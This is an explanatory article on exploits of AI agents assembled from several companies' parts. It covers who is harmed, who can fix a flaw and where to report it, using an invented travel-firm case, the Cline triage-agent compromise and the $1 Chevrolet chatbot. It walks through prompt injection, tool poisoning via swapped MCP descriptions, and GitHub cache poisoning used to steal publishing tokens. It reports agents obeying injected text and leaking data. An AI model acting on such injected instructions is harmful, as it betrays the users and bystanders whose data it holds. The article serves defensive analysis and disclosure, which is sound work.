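# Exploits of AI agents built from several companies' parts: who is harmed, who must fix them and where to report them

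## The parties behind an AI agent and what an exploit does to them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can read data and take actions for someone. While a chatbot can draft a reply to a customer, an agent can also look up the customer's booking, change the date and send the reply. Most agents on the market combine parts from several companies. One company trains the model, another builds the product around it, others supply the connections to mailboxes and databases, and the organisation that buys the product decides what it may access. An attacker who exploits such an agent can harm people who have no dealings with any of these companies. Fixing the flaw may take more than one of them, and whoever finds it may not know where to report it.

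The word "agent" has no agreed definition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build the most advanced models, defines an agent in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) as a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal on a user's behalf. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) also requires the system to keep track of its state from one exchange to the next and carry out plans of several steps. The tools matter most for questions of harm and repair, because a model needs them to do things like empty a database, though it can mislead a reader without them.

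*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Nearly all ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, and outside China only those three companies ran models of their own. A business that buys an agent from an ordinary software company usually gets another company's model inside it.

### Tools and the Model Context Protocol

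A language model only produces text. For it to act, the software around it has to detect a request in that text, run the matching function, called a tool, and return the result to the model. A calendar search is one such tool. Many developers take the code for these steps from a framework, a reusable library that passes messages between the model and its tools, such as the popular LangChain.

Agents often use tools run by other companies, and they need a shared protocol to find and call them. The usual one is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. In July 2026 the project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Of the 30 agents in the index, 20 supported the standard. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* cites Anthropic's own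 list of adopters, which includes ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, so the protocol now links products of competing companies.

MCP has three parts. The host is the application that the user works in. The server is a program that offers tools or data. The client is a component that the host creates to maintain its connection to one server. The Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation uses Visual Studio Code, a program for writing software, as an example of a host. Visual Studio Code creates one client when it connects to the server of Sentry, an error-tracking service, and another when it connects to a second server. "Server" here means the program, wherever it runs. Sentry's runs on Sentry's own platform, while a server that gives access to a user's files may run on the user's laptop.

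A tool call begins when the client requests the server's list of tools, which gives each tool's name, a plain-language description and the expected inputs. The host gathers the lists from all connected servers and gives them to the model. When the model's output requests a tool, the host intercepts the request, passes it to the right server and adds the response to the conversation. Text written by outsiders therefore reaches the model in at least two places, the tool's description and its response.

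Any check on this traffic has to happen in the products themselves. The Model Context Protocol architecture page assigns security policy and user consent to the host. But *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance sheet from the US National Security Agency, notes that, according to the standard's own documentation, the protocol cannot enforce its security principles. MCP works both with products that ask the user before each sensitive action and with products that do not.

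### Prompt injection and tool poisoning

In a prompt injection, an attacker places text where a model will read it, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. This works because the model receives both its instructions and the content it reads as text, and can't reliably tell them apart. In direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the system. In indirect injection, which matters far more for agents, the attacker plants them in something the agent will fetch, such as a web page. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, an email from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions that make the user's email agent collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker.

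Chu traces the weakness to a ranking of instructions that agents fail to follow in practice. The developer's instructions should outrank the operator's, the operator's should outrank the user's, and material from the surrounding environment should come last. Most agents instead trust what their tools return, so an agent can treat a stranger's email as a command.

Tool poisoning is prompt injection hidden in a tool's description or output. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to both a trusted WhatsApp connector and a malicious MCP server. The description of the malicious server's tool steered the agent into handing over the user's WhatsApp messages. The server hid this by showing a harmless description at installation and replacing it after its second use. The attack required no change to the trusted connector.

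How often such an attack succeeds depends heavily on the model. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested 45 attack scenarios against 18 models in 12 configurations, made up of 11 frameworks and a direct connection to the model. The success rate ranged from 0.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro. A run counted as a success once the agent issued the attacker's call, and the researchers confirmed the theft of their planted secret in only 12% of the successes. The gap between models is still too wide for the counting method to explain. None of the frameworks inspected the descriptions it passed on.

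### Who the parties are

The user gives the agent its tasks. The deployer is the organisation that runs the agent and decides what it can access. The application maker builds the agent product around a model, often with code from a framework maker. The model vendor trains the model and offers it to others, and the tool provider writes or runs a tool or data connector that the agent calls. The protocol maintainer looks after the shared standard for these connections. For the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a group of Core Maintainers decides matters such as the release schedule, which is now two versions a year, according to the MCP blog.

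The last party is the bystander, a person or organisation that neither runs nor uses the agent but is harmed by an exploit of it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar party at the far end of the AI supply chain, the "recipient", who experiences the AI's action but had no part in producing it.

Other documents divide these roles differently, so the same word can refer to different companies. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, the "deployer" is the firm that adapts a model to a particular use, which here is called the application maker. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the European Union's AI Act distinguishes model providers, system providers and deployers, and its deployer is the organisation that uses the finished system. "Developer" is more ambiguous still, because the Frontier Model Forum uses it for both the builder of the agent and the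 company responsible for the underlying model. Anyone who reads that "the developer" should fix something therefore needs to check which company the writer means.

One company may also hold several roles, and its roles may differ between products. OpenAI supplies both the model and the application for ChatGPT Agent. In the Breeze agents of HubSpot, a maker of business software, OpenAI is only the model vendor. HubSpot builds the platform, and its business customers configure and run the agents. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a joint product in which neither the platform provider nor the customer fully controls or sees what the other contributes. Even when OpenAI supplies both the model and the application, it has limited control over what happens when its agent interacts with an external tool.

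### Four questions that need separate answers

After an exploit, people tend to ask whose fault it was, which combines four questions: who is harmed, whose component contains the flaw, who can fix it, and who is accountable for it.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) makes a useful distinction between "AI subjects", who bear the harm of an incident, and "AI actors", the organisations that provide or deploy the system and can prevent such harm. It also cites earlier research on incident databases, which found that the people harmed are often not users of the system. Those databases cover all kinds of AI, from chatbots to search engines, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens with agents. The distinction still applies to agents, since an agent with access to other people's data can harm people who don't use it.

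The second question sometimes has a clear answer. MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers, accepted input without verifying it, which let attackers run their own code. Version 0.14.1 fixed this. The flaw was in one component with one maker. The NSA also discusses the connector for GitHub, the code-hosting service, where fault is harder to assign. A user gives the connector blanket permission to act on their behalf in public and private repositories, and a malicious tool could use that permission to copy private material into public view. One can blame the breadth of the permission, the user who granted it or the tool that abused it. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog argues that the risk belongs to the session as a whole and not to any single server, because people routinely combine tools from several servers. On that view, there may be no single faulty component.

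Knowing where a flaw is does not settle who can fix it. Models fall for injected instructions, and nobody yet knows how to make them immune. But the email attack that the Frontier Model Forum describes fails if the agent can send mail only to approved recipients, and setting that limit doesn't require changing the model. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that some risks are best treated inside the model, because otherwise every application maker has to build the same safeguard. It also argues that the model provider cannot fully anticipate dangers that arise only when the model is combined with particular tools.

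Who must answer for the harm depends on law, contract and sometimes reputation, and it can be a party that had no way to repair the flaw. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) examined the terms of nine providers whose AI systems help write software, and found that they consistently leave responsibility for correctness and compliance with the user. These terms bind only the people who accept them, so a harmed bystander cannot use them to find out where to turn. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) considers several parties who might be responsible, including the agent's owner, the user who triggered the action, the framework's developers and the model provider, but does not settle which of them is.

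### The vocabulary of reporting

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that an attacker can use to make it do something its owner did not permit. An exploit is the use of that weakness. Coordinated disclosure means privately telling those who can fix a vulnerability, and later telling the public, on an agreed schedule. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public identifier that lets people track one vulnerability across products. The flaw in MCP Inspector is CVE-2025-49596. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is an organisation allowed to assign these identifiers within a stated scope, often its own products.

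### An invented case: the travel firm

Suppose a travel firm buys an email assistant as an online service. The company that sells the assistant runs it on another company's model. To answer questions about bookings, the assistant reads the firm's customer database through an MCP connector from a third company. It uses the login of the employee it is working for, which can read 12,000 customer records, far more than any one reply could need.

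An outsider then sends the employee an email that looks like an ordinary enquiry but contains hidden instructions. When the assistant processes the email, the model treats those instructions as part of its task and requests the customer records. The connector returns the records because the login is valid, and the assistant sends them to an address outside the firm.

This attack is prompt injection without tool poisoning, because the connector is not malicious and works as designed. Each step is also within the assistant's permissions, since it may read mail, query the database and send messages. Chu lists harm from a combination of authorised actions among the properties that set attacks on agents apart. The travel firm's assistant has all three elements of what security practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate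 with the outside.

The parties include the framework maker on the assumption that the assistant's maker used some code written by others, as is common in practice.

| Role | In the travel-firm case |
|---|---|
| User | The employee who works with the assistant |
| Deployer | The travel firm, which bought the assistant and set its access |
| Application maker | The company that sells the assistant, which is the MCP host |
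| Framework maker | The supplier of the reusable code inside the assistant |
| Model vendor | The company whose model the assistant runs |
| Tool provider | The third company, whose connector is the MCP server |
| Protocol maintainer | The maintainers of MCP |
| Bystanders | The customers in the 12,000 records, who never used the assistant |

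## Working out who is harmed

Investigators can work out who was harmed more reliably by starting with what the exploit did, and then finding the people it affected, than by starting with the owner of the login the attacker used. The login's owner is usually the first person or company identified, but the harm may fall on others. In the travel-firm case, the login belongs to an employee who may lose nothing, while the 12,000 customers whose records went to the attacker have no login at the firm.

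### From effects to people

The first step is to list every effect of the exploit. Most fall into one of five kinds: the attacker read data, changed data, moved money, stopped a service or gained access to something. Access is the easiest to leave off, because nothing visible may have come of it yet. But a stolen password belongs on the list, because the thief can use it long after someone has fixed the original flaw.

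Working out who is harmed by each effect means asking whose asset it was, whose login the attacker used and who bears the loss. The three answers are often the same person when a burglar takes a laptop, but they tend to differ with an agent, because it uses a login someone has lent it to work on data an organisation has collected about other people. For personal data, the first question also has two answers. A row in the travel firm's database is both the firm's business record and the customer's home address, and a leak harms each of them differently.

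The next step is to trace each loss to people outside the system. A booking may name a travelling companion who never dealt with the firm. The trip dates show when a house will be empty, and a genuine booking number makes a fake invoice convincing.

One harm can lead to another indefinitely, so the analysis needs a limit. FIRST, a non-profit organisation that supports computer security response teams, sets a sensible one in its rules for scoring vulnerabilities, the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023). Analysts count only a reasonable final outcome that they are confident an attacker can achieve. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) applies this to a web server that reveals an administrator's password. If the analyst doesn't know of anywhere the attacker could log in with it, the analyst counts only the loss of the password. For the travel firm,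 the loss of the records is certain and fraud against the customers is a serious possibility, so both belong in a report, but in separate columns.

The same caution applies to a flaw that nobody has exploited yet. Its finder can only list what an attacker could do, and should check that the whole attack works, because an agent can make the call the attacker wants without leaking anything.

In the travel-firm case, the attacker read data and briefly gained control of the assistant, which sent an email that nobody had approved. The attacker changed no records and moved no money, and the service kept running. This affected the parties as follows.

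| Party | What the exploit did | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | The attacker used their login and sent mail in their name | Time, and perhaps blame at work |
| Travel firm | It lost control of 12,000 records | The cost of investigating and of warning customers, and perhaps lost business |
| Customers | A stranger holds their details and travel plans | Exposure to fraud and intrusion, which nobody can undo |
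| Application maker | The attacker misdirected its product but took nothing from it | Repair work, perhaps lost sales |
| Connector maker | Its connector answered a request with a valid login | None directly |
| Model vendor | Its model followed the attacker's text | None directly |

The firm is a victim here, but it may also owe its customers a warning or compensation, depending on the law.

### How CVSS divides the harm

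Security teams commonly score the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which FIRST maintains. The ratings behind the score describe harm better than the score does. In version 4, which FIRST released in November 2023, an analyst rates three kinds of loss as high, low or none. Loss of confidentiality means someone saw what they should not have seen. Loss of integrity means someone altered something, or nobody can trust it any longer. Loss of availability means something stopped working or slowed down. The analyst rates each loss twice, first for the vulnerable system and then for any "subsequent systems", meaning other systems that the exploit affects.

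The result depends on where the vulnerable system ends. FIRST defines a system as computing logic with a coherent function and a set of security policies. In practice, a product that serves a purpose for its buyer forms one system with any part that serves only that product. For example, a database that only a smart speaker uses is part of the speaker's system. But when a flaw in a web application lets an attacker tamper with visitors' browsers, FIRST counts the browsers as subsequent systems.

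In the travel-firm case, the vulnerable system is the email assistant, which followed the outsider's text as an instruction. The attacker's control over the assistant is a loss of integrity in that system. Assuming that staff also use the customer database without the assistant, the database is a subsequent system, and the theft of its records is a loss of confidentiality. The firm's mail service, which staff also use directly, is another subsequent system, and the unapproved email sent through it is a loss of integrity. Availability impact is "none" for both the vulnerable system and the subsequent systems.

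Another analyst could defend moving the stolen records to the first heading, because the assistant already had a valid route to them through the connector and the employee's login. In its guide, FIRST finds no subsequent impact where an application already had a valid route to a shared resource. It also usually treats an attack on a database as harm to the vulnerable system alone when the database and its web application share credentials.

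Software maintainers also have trouble deciding where one system ends and another begins. In *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, a discussion on the forum of the wiki software XWiki, one participant had always counted access to the rest of the server as harm outside XWiki. FIRST, in its own example of a similar flaw, counts the whole web server as one system. Since the boundary is a judgement, a report should state which boundary it uses and separately name the people affected.

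Intigriti, which runs reward programmes for people who find security flaws, argues that ordinary CVSS can rate a prompt injection that makes a customer-service chatbot call its order-lookup tool. That seems right for the technical effects, but FIRST places the number of customers affected, monetary losses, regulatory requirements and damage to reputation outside the scope of CVSS. A flaw that lets an attacker read a whole customer database can therefore get the same rating whether the database covers 12 customers or 12,000.

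FIRST's CVSS score takes little account of harm to people who don't run any of the affected systems. When an attacker crashes a web server, FIRST calls the effect on its users secondary and does not count them as part of any subsequent system. An analyst can add a rating for human safety, but it covers only major physical injuries or worse. The score does not count a customer's loss of savings to a fake invoice.

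### The compromise of Cline

Cline is an open-source AI assistant for writing software. In February 2026 someone published an unauthorised version of its command-line program. The attacker had probably exploited an AI agent, but the people who installed the unauthorised version had no connection to that agent.

That agent was separate from Cline's coding assistant. Cline keeps its code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue, a public note that reports a bug or asks for a change. On 21 December 2025 Cline added the agent to sort new issues and write a first response to them. The agent ran Anthropic's Claude on GitHub's service for automated jobs. Any GitHub user could trigger it by opening an issue, and its settings allowed the model to run commands on the machine running the job.

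In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) describes how an attack would work. Cline's setup pasted the title of each issue into the model's prompt. An attacker could write a title that looked like an error message and contained an instruction to install a helper package. The package would run the attacker's code during installation, before the model could inspect it. Claude followed the instruction in every test Khan ran on his own copy of the project.

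This alone gained the attacker little, because the triage job had limited permissions and the only secret it could reach directly was Cline's key for using Claude. But GitHub's automated jobs share a cache of reusable files. An attacker could flood the cache with more than 10 gigabytes of junk, so that GitHub discarded the genuine files, and then put doctored ones in their place. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the job that publishes Cline's nightly test version would load the doctored files. The attacker's code would then be running in the job that holds Cline's publishing tokens, which work like passwords for programs. The nightly tokens could also be used to publish full releases.

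Khan reported all this privately on New Year's Day. The dates below come from his timeline and from Cline's *Postmortem* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | Khan files a private report on GitHub and emails the contact address on Cline's trust page |
| 8 January | Khan emails a Cline developer, after another researcher has raised the matter in Cline's Discord chat |
| 18 January | Khan sends a direct message to Cline's chief executive on X |
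| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly release jobs fail in a way that suggests someone has planted files in the cache |
| 7 February | Khan emails again and receives only a ticket number |
| 9 February | Khan publishes. Cline removes the triage agent within 30 minutes and starts replacing its credentials, but deletes the wrong npm token |
| 10 February | Cline confirms the report. An anonymous sender tells Khan that they hold working Cline credentials, and he passes this on to Cline |
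| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has replaced every publishing token and that users need do nothing |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Someone uses the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 |
| 17 February, 11:23 to 11:30 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0, marks 2.3.0 as deprecated and revokes the right token |

The surviving token was for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. Cline had checked its work on an npm management page that showed no active tokens, but it did not display the exposed one. In its reply of 11 February, the company also conceded that it had taken unacceptably long to respond to the first report.

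Only Cline had private notice of the flaw. Khan's timeline lists his contacts with Cline but gives no date on which Anthropic, GitHub or npm heard of it. Cline's users could learn of the flaw from Khan's 9 February post, which advised them to turn off automatic updates. Cline published an advisory on the bad release on 17 February, and the GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) followed two days later.

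The attacker took over an automated job, obtained a publishing token and altered a release, which put software on other people's computers. The release was published through Cline's own npm account. The computers belonged to developers or their employers, who bore that part of the loss. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Sai Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in the roughly eight hours before Cline acted. That is not a count of people, because build servers download packages automatically and one developer may install a package several times.

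The only change from the previous release was an added instruction that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent that can run commands and read the whole disk. Security companies disagreed about how much this mattered. Likhith, of StepSecurity, warned that OpenClaw sets up a background service that survives restarts, and that it could expose cloud credentials on build servers. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* rated the overall impact as low. Endor Labs researcher Henrik Plate, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), said that the installation neither included nor started that service. Likhith also pointed to a critical flaw in OpenClaw, but it affected only versions before 2026.1.29, and the added instruction fetched the latest version.

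The lower estimate looks better supported, and Cline reported no evidence that user data had leaked, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. Cline described the payload as benign, which is fair to OpenClaw's makers, but the unauthorised installation was not harmless. The affected developers had to find and remove a powerful program that they had not chosen to have on their machines.

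The harm could easily have been greater, because the stolen credentials could also have included the tokens for Cline's code editor extension, which had passed five million installs. Cline had successfully replaced those tokens, and the extension was unaffected.

Some companies had more than one role in this case. Anthropic was the model vendor and also made the program that connected Claude to GitHub's jobs. GitHub ran the jobs and the shared cache, and npm distributed the package. Cline was the deployer of the triage agent, the application maker of the coding assistant and a victim of the theft. The developers used Cline's coding assistant but neither ran nor used the triage agent, so they were bystanders to the exploit. The AI Incident Database lists Cline, users of its command-line program and software developers as the harmed parties, which matches the trace.

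Khan calls the triage agent the most obvious way in, but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it. But *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* states that the attacker found Khan's proof of concept, which was publicly visible before he announced it, and used it against Cline. Khan had been careful to test only on a copy of the project. If the paper's account is right, someone who finds a flaw and tests it on a copy should also keep the copy private.

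### When the user is the attacker

In December 2023 Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealership in California, had a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions. It ran on ChatGPT, and the dealership got it from Fullpath, which sells software to car dealers. Chris White, a software engineer who was shopping for a car, noticed the ChatGPT label and got the chatbot to write computer code for him. His screenshots spread, and other visitors joined in. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, one of them, Chris Bakke, instructed the chatbot to agree with anything the customer said and to call each reply a legally binding offer. The chatbot then agreed to sell him a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar.

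This was direct prompt injection, and the user was the attacker. He didn't need anyone's login because the chat window was open to the public. The dealership would have borne the loss of the car, which had a base price of $53,659 according to WardsAuto. Its staff refused to go through with the deal, so no money moved, but they would have had a harder problem if the agent had been able to issue sales contracts.

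Customers who had no part in the prank did lose a small convenience, though. Fullpath shut the chatbot down on the Watsonville site, and VentureBeat reported that other affected dealerships were disabling theirs. Fullpath's chief executive said most people used the chatbots for things like booking a service appointment. The company said no dealership data leaked in more than 3,000 attempts over the weekend, according to The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership's AI Chatbot*.

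Frank Landymore, in *Car Dealership Disturbed When Its AI Is Caught Offering Chevys for $1*, presumed that no dealers were harmed and called the affair a headache for Fullpath, the vendor. He was roughly right about the size of the dealership's loss, but a vendor's embarrassment is the wrong measure of harm, because it depends on how widely the screenshots spread. A leak of 12,000 customer records may embarrass nobody for months while still putting the customers at risk. The AI Incident Database lists the dealership and General Motors, the maker of Chevrolet cars, as the harmed parties and Fullpath only among the developers.

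The kind of product also doesn't show who was harmed. When a dealership's chatbot names a wrong price, the victim may be the user or the dealership. OECD's *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026) describes a case from June 2026 in which a chatbot mistakenly offered a customer an inflated price for his car, enough to cover the balance of his loan. No attacker was involved. The dealership withdrew the offer, leaving the customer with the loss, and honoured it only after media attention. In the Watsonville case, a user had tried to make the dealership take the loss.

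### Victims missing from the list

An investigator who stops at the account holder can miss other victims. Npm's records for the bad Cline release listed the publisher as "clinebotorg", Cline's own account, so an investigator who looked no further would have recorded one company with one stolen token. A quick check is to compare the list of victims with the list of accounts the attacker used. If the two are identical, the tracing has probably stopped too early.

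Investigators also overlook bystanders because the documents they work from often leave bystanders out. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), works through a case much like the travel firm's, in which a prompt injection makes a customer-facing chatbot reveal personal information from a connected database. It names four accountable parties: the model provider, the platform provider, the application developer and the deploying organisation. None of the framework's eight roles is the person whose information leaked. The closest is the "AI system user", which covers only people who use the application.

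The framework reasonably leaves out bystanders, because it assigns duties and they have none. But if someone copied its list of roles into an incident report, the report would leave out the travel firm's customers, who have the most to lose. A report should put them first, with their number and the kinds of data that leaked, so that whoever receives it can see at once that there are people to warn.

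## Working out who can fix the flaw

The party that can stop the next attack may have lost nothing and may not have built the component that misbehaved. A list of the people harmed is therefore useful for deciding whom to warn, but it may not include that party. An investigator can find it by writing out the attack as a series of steps. The attacker needs every step to work, so anyone who can reliably block one of them can stop the attack.

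### The attack as a chain of steps

For each step, the investigator notes which party could block it, how reliably, how much usefulness the agent would lose, and how many deployments the change would protect. A model vendor's improvement reaches every product that uses the model, while a setting the travel firm changes protects only that firm.

Here is the chain for the travel-firm case. The ratings are judgements about an invented example, and another firm might rate the same measures differently.

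| Step | Who could break it, and how | Reliability | Cost to usefulness | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The outsider's email reaches the assistant | The firm lets the assistant read mail only from known senders | High against strangers, low against a hijacked account | High, because new customers are strangers | One firm |
| The model follows the hidden instructions | The model vendor trains the model to resist them | Varies greatly between models | Usually low | Every product on that model |
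| The assistant requests the customer records | The application maker allows lookups only for the customer who wrote | High if program code enforces it | Moderate, because people also ask about other people's bookings | Every buyer of the assistant |
| The connector returns 12,000 records | The firm gives the assistant its own login, which reaches few records | High | Low | One firm |
| The assistant emails the records out | The application maker or the firm filters outgoing mail | Partial | Low to moderate, because filters also stop genuine replies | Every buyer, or one firm |

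A measure that works well in one deployment can be useless in another. The Frontier Model Forum's email agent is safe if it can write only to approved recipients, but the travel firm can't use such a list because it answers strangers. Letting the agent reply only to the sender doesn't help either, because in this case the sender is the attacker. The narrow login suits this firm much better.

The table leaves out one common proposal, having the employee approve each action. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, give reasons to rate it low. Their team at IBM Research attacked two commercial agent products in 2025. One helped developers resolve issues on GitHub and started work when a developer put a special tag on an issue. Its makers argued that anyone who added the tag consented to everything the agent then did. But an attacker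 could add text to the issue that the agent read but GitHub's page did not display, so the developer was approving something they couldn't see. The product's list of permitted commands also failed, because some of them could run forbidden ones.

Approval is more useful when the person giving it sees the action itself. An employee will probably stop an outgoing email if they see that 12,000 records are attached, but probably not if they see only a button marked "send reply".

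*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to 49 attacks on systems that use MCP. It assigns each attack a primary defence, at the earliest point where someone has enough authority and information to prevent it, and a secondary defence that limits the damage if the primary one fails. It makes the model provider responsible for the primary defence against prompt injection, and the registries and marketplaces that distribute tools responsible for the primary defence against tool poisoning. But a registry can only examine what a tool's maker submits, so the host has to catch a tool that turns malicious after approval.

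A later defence can be more dependable than the earliest one. In the travel-firm case, the model has the first chance to stop the attack, but the login is safer to rely on. Published responsibility tables assign some of these duties in advance, but they can't show which step was easiest to break in a particular attack.

### Quick mitigation and lasting repair

The party that can act immediately often can't solve the problem. The travel firm can stop the leak within minutes by disconnecting the assistant from the customer database. But the assistant then can't answer questions about bookings, so the firm will want to reconnect it. A lasting repair blocks the attack while letting the assistant do its job. Here that means a separate login with narrow access. Ideally, the application maker would also change its default so that other buyers get the same protection.

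The finder should state in the report whether they are asking for a mitigation or a fix, and from whom. Cline removed its triage agent within half an hour of Khan's post. That was a good mitigation, but the exposed publishing token still worked, and someone used it eight days later. A change that blocks only the original attack's wording is also a mitigation, which the finder can check for by retrying the attack with different wording.

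### The party that can prevent the harm most cheaply

When several parties could each have prevented a harm, one rule from the economics of law puts the duty on whoever could have done so at the lowest cost. Economists call that party the least-cost avoider, an idea the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Cost includes lost usefulness as well as money. The travel firm could prevent every attack of this kind by giving up the assistant, but losing the assistant would itself be a high cost.

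The answer can change with the number of deployments. Suppose that a narrow login takes the travel firm two hours to set up, and that the assistant has 5,000 business customers. If every customer does this work, it takes 10,000 hours in total, and in practice many will never do it. If the application maker can make narrow access the default with 400 hours of programming, it is the cheaper avoider for the whole market, even though the travel firm is the cheaper one for its own case. (These figures are invented too.)

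The main objection to the rule is that it makes one party responsible when the cheapest prevention may need several. The firm can restrict the login only if the connector supports limited access and the assistant can use a login other than the employee's. If the firm has the whole duty, the connector's maker has little reason to add support for limited access. Another problem is that the companies that know what a fix would cost are the ones that would have to pay for it. The rule is still useful for deciding whom to approach first, but it is a poor reason to excuse the others.

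### What each change would save the travel firm

The figures in this comparison are invented. Suppose the model follows 10% of attacks like the one in the email, and a successful attack takes every record the login can reach. The expected loss, meaning the average over many attempts, is then 1,200 records.

| Change | Calculation | Expected loss per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12,000 × 10% | 1,200 records |
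| A model that follows 1% of attacks | 12,000 × 1% | 120 records |
| An outbound filter that misses 20% of leaks | 12,000 × 10% × 20% | 240 records |
| A login that reaches only 50 records | 50 × 10% | 5 records |

The narrow login is much better on average, and its real advantage is even larger than that. If an attacker finds wording that works every time, the firm with the narrow login loses 50 records, while the firm with the better model can lose all 12,000. Attackers can also keep trying. If a model follows 1% of attacks and each attempt is independent, someone who sends 100 emails has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

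The expected loss with combined defences can only be found by testing them together, against the same attacks. Multiplying the rates for a model that follows 1% of attacks and a filter that misses 20% of leaks gives an expected loss of 24 records. This is correct only if the filter does as well against the attacks that fooled the model as it does against attacks in general. An attacker skilled enough to fool the better model may also know how to disguise the records on the way out. If the filter misses all of those cases, the expected loss stays at 120 records.

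### How much depends on the model

The invented rates of 10% and 1% both fall within the range that Shaikh and Montaruli, two researchers at the software company Dynatrace, measured in July 2026 and published that November. However, they tested tool poisoning, not hostile email. They connected each agent to a legitimate MCP server with five working tools and to a malicious server of their own. A shared folder held a planted secret. The user's request was harmless, but the attacker's text was written to make the agent send data to an address the researchers controlled.

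The 45 scenarios, 18 models and 12 configurations gave 9,720 combinations. Of these, 505 crashed or could not run. The attack succeeded in 2,113 of the remaining 9,215, or 22.9%.

The choice of model made the largest difference. Anthropic's three newest models in the study, including Claude Fable 5, each failed less than 2% of the time, while its older Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 14.5% of the time. But Mistral Large 3 failed more often than the older Mistral Large 2, at 43.7% against 21.6%. In four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model's output identified the text as a prompt injection, but the model still made the attacker's call.

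Nine of the 12 configurations had success rates between 23% and 26%. The direct connection was one of the nine, at 25.3%, so most frameworks protected the agent no better than having no framework at all. The three exceptions came from side effects of their design:

- AG2 had a rate of 4.6%, because it rarely completed the outgoing call that the attacker wanted.
- Pydantic AI had a rate of 16.6%. It refuses to load two tools with the same name, which blocked the scenarios that imitated a legitimate tool.
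- Smolagents had a rate of 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as program code, and the researchers think this bypasses safety training that used a more structured format.

Llama 4 Maverick's success rate differed by as much as 36.5 percentage points among the nine similar frameworks, which the overall rates don't show. A developer therefore can't assume that a framework makes no difference to a particular model.

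The evidence for the 2,113 successes varies in strength. In 12.1% of them, the researchers' server received the planted secret. In another 23.0%, it received a request without the secret. In the remaining 64.9%, the agent made a call that served the attacker, but the researchers' server received no request. Most of those calls went to tools on the malicious server, which the researchers had built to record the call without forwarding anything. A real attacker's server would have received whatever the call contained, so 12.1% probably underestimates how often a real attack would steal something, though counting every success as a theft would overestimate it.

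Shaikh and Montaruli also tested whether a framework could catch poisoned tools by scanning their descriptions for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and unusual length. The scanner rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%). Most of the false alarms came from descriptions that legitimately told the model to use a different tool for some tasks. The scanner missed attacks that arrived in a tool's response, and others phrased as company policy or written in another language.

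This result is a useful check on the finding by Rostamzadeh and colleagues that nearly all of the 13 defence products they reviewed covered tool poisoning. They counted a product as covering an attack if its design put it in a position to stop the attack, but they did not measure how often it would do so.

The study covers only a fraction of the roughly 50 frameworks that support MCP, and it tested models as they stood on three days in July. Each test was a single exchange with the user, and the researchers measured data theft but not tampering or disruption. The most important limit for comparing models is that they all faced the same attacks, which came from published techniques. A model may have done well because its training included similar attacks, and it might do worse against a new one. The measurements were stable, though, since a second full run changed the overall rate by only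 0.1 percentage points.

The study gives deployers a good reason to ask which model an agent runs on before they buy it. It is less useful after an exploit, because the application maker usually chooses the model and a deployer such as the travel firm may be unable to change it.

### Five reports and five rejections

Shaikh and Montaruli reported their findings to four organisations before publication. They filed five reports, two of them with LangChain, and all five were unsuccessful.

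| Recipient | Subject of the report | Reason for rejecting it | Who would have to act instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Authenticity of data from MCP servers | The library should pass the data on exactly as it arrives | Nobody named; the researchers infer the model vendor |
| LangChain | Tool inputs that skip validation | The software works as intended | Nobody named; the researchers infer the model vendor |
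| Microsoft, for its AutoGen framework | Changes to a tool's definition | The attacker must already control an MCP server, and AutoGen's documentation treats those as trusted | Whoever connects the server |
| The MCP software kit | Tools that change after approval | Protection comes from the host's review of tool calls | The host, meaning the application maker |
| deepset, for its Haystack framework | Tool poisoning | This is trusted configuration and not a vulnerability in the framework | Users, who should vet the servers they connect |

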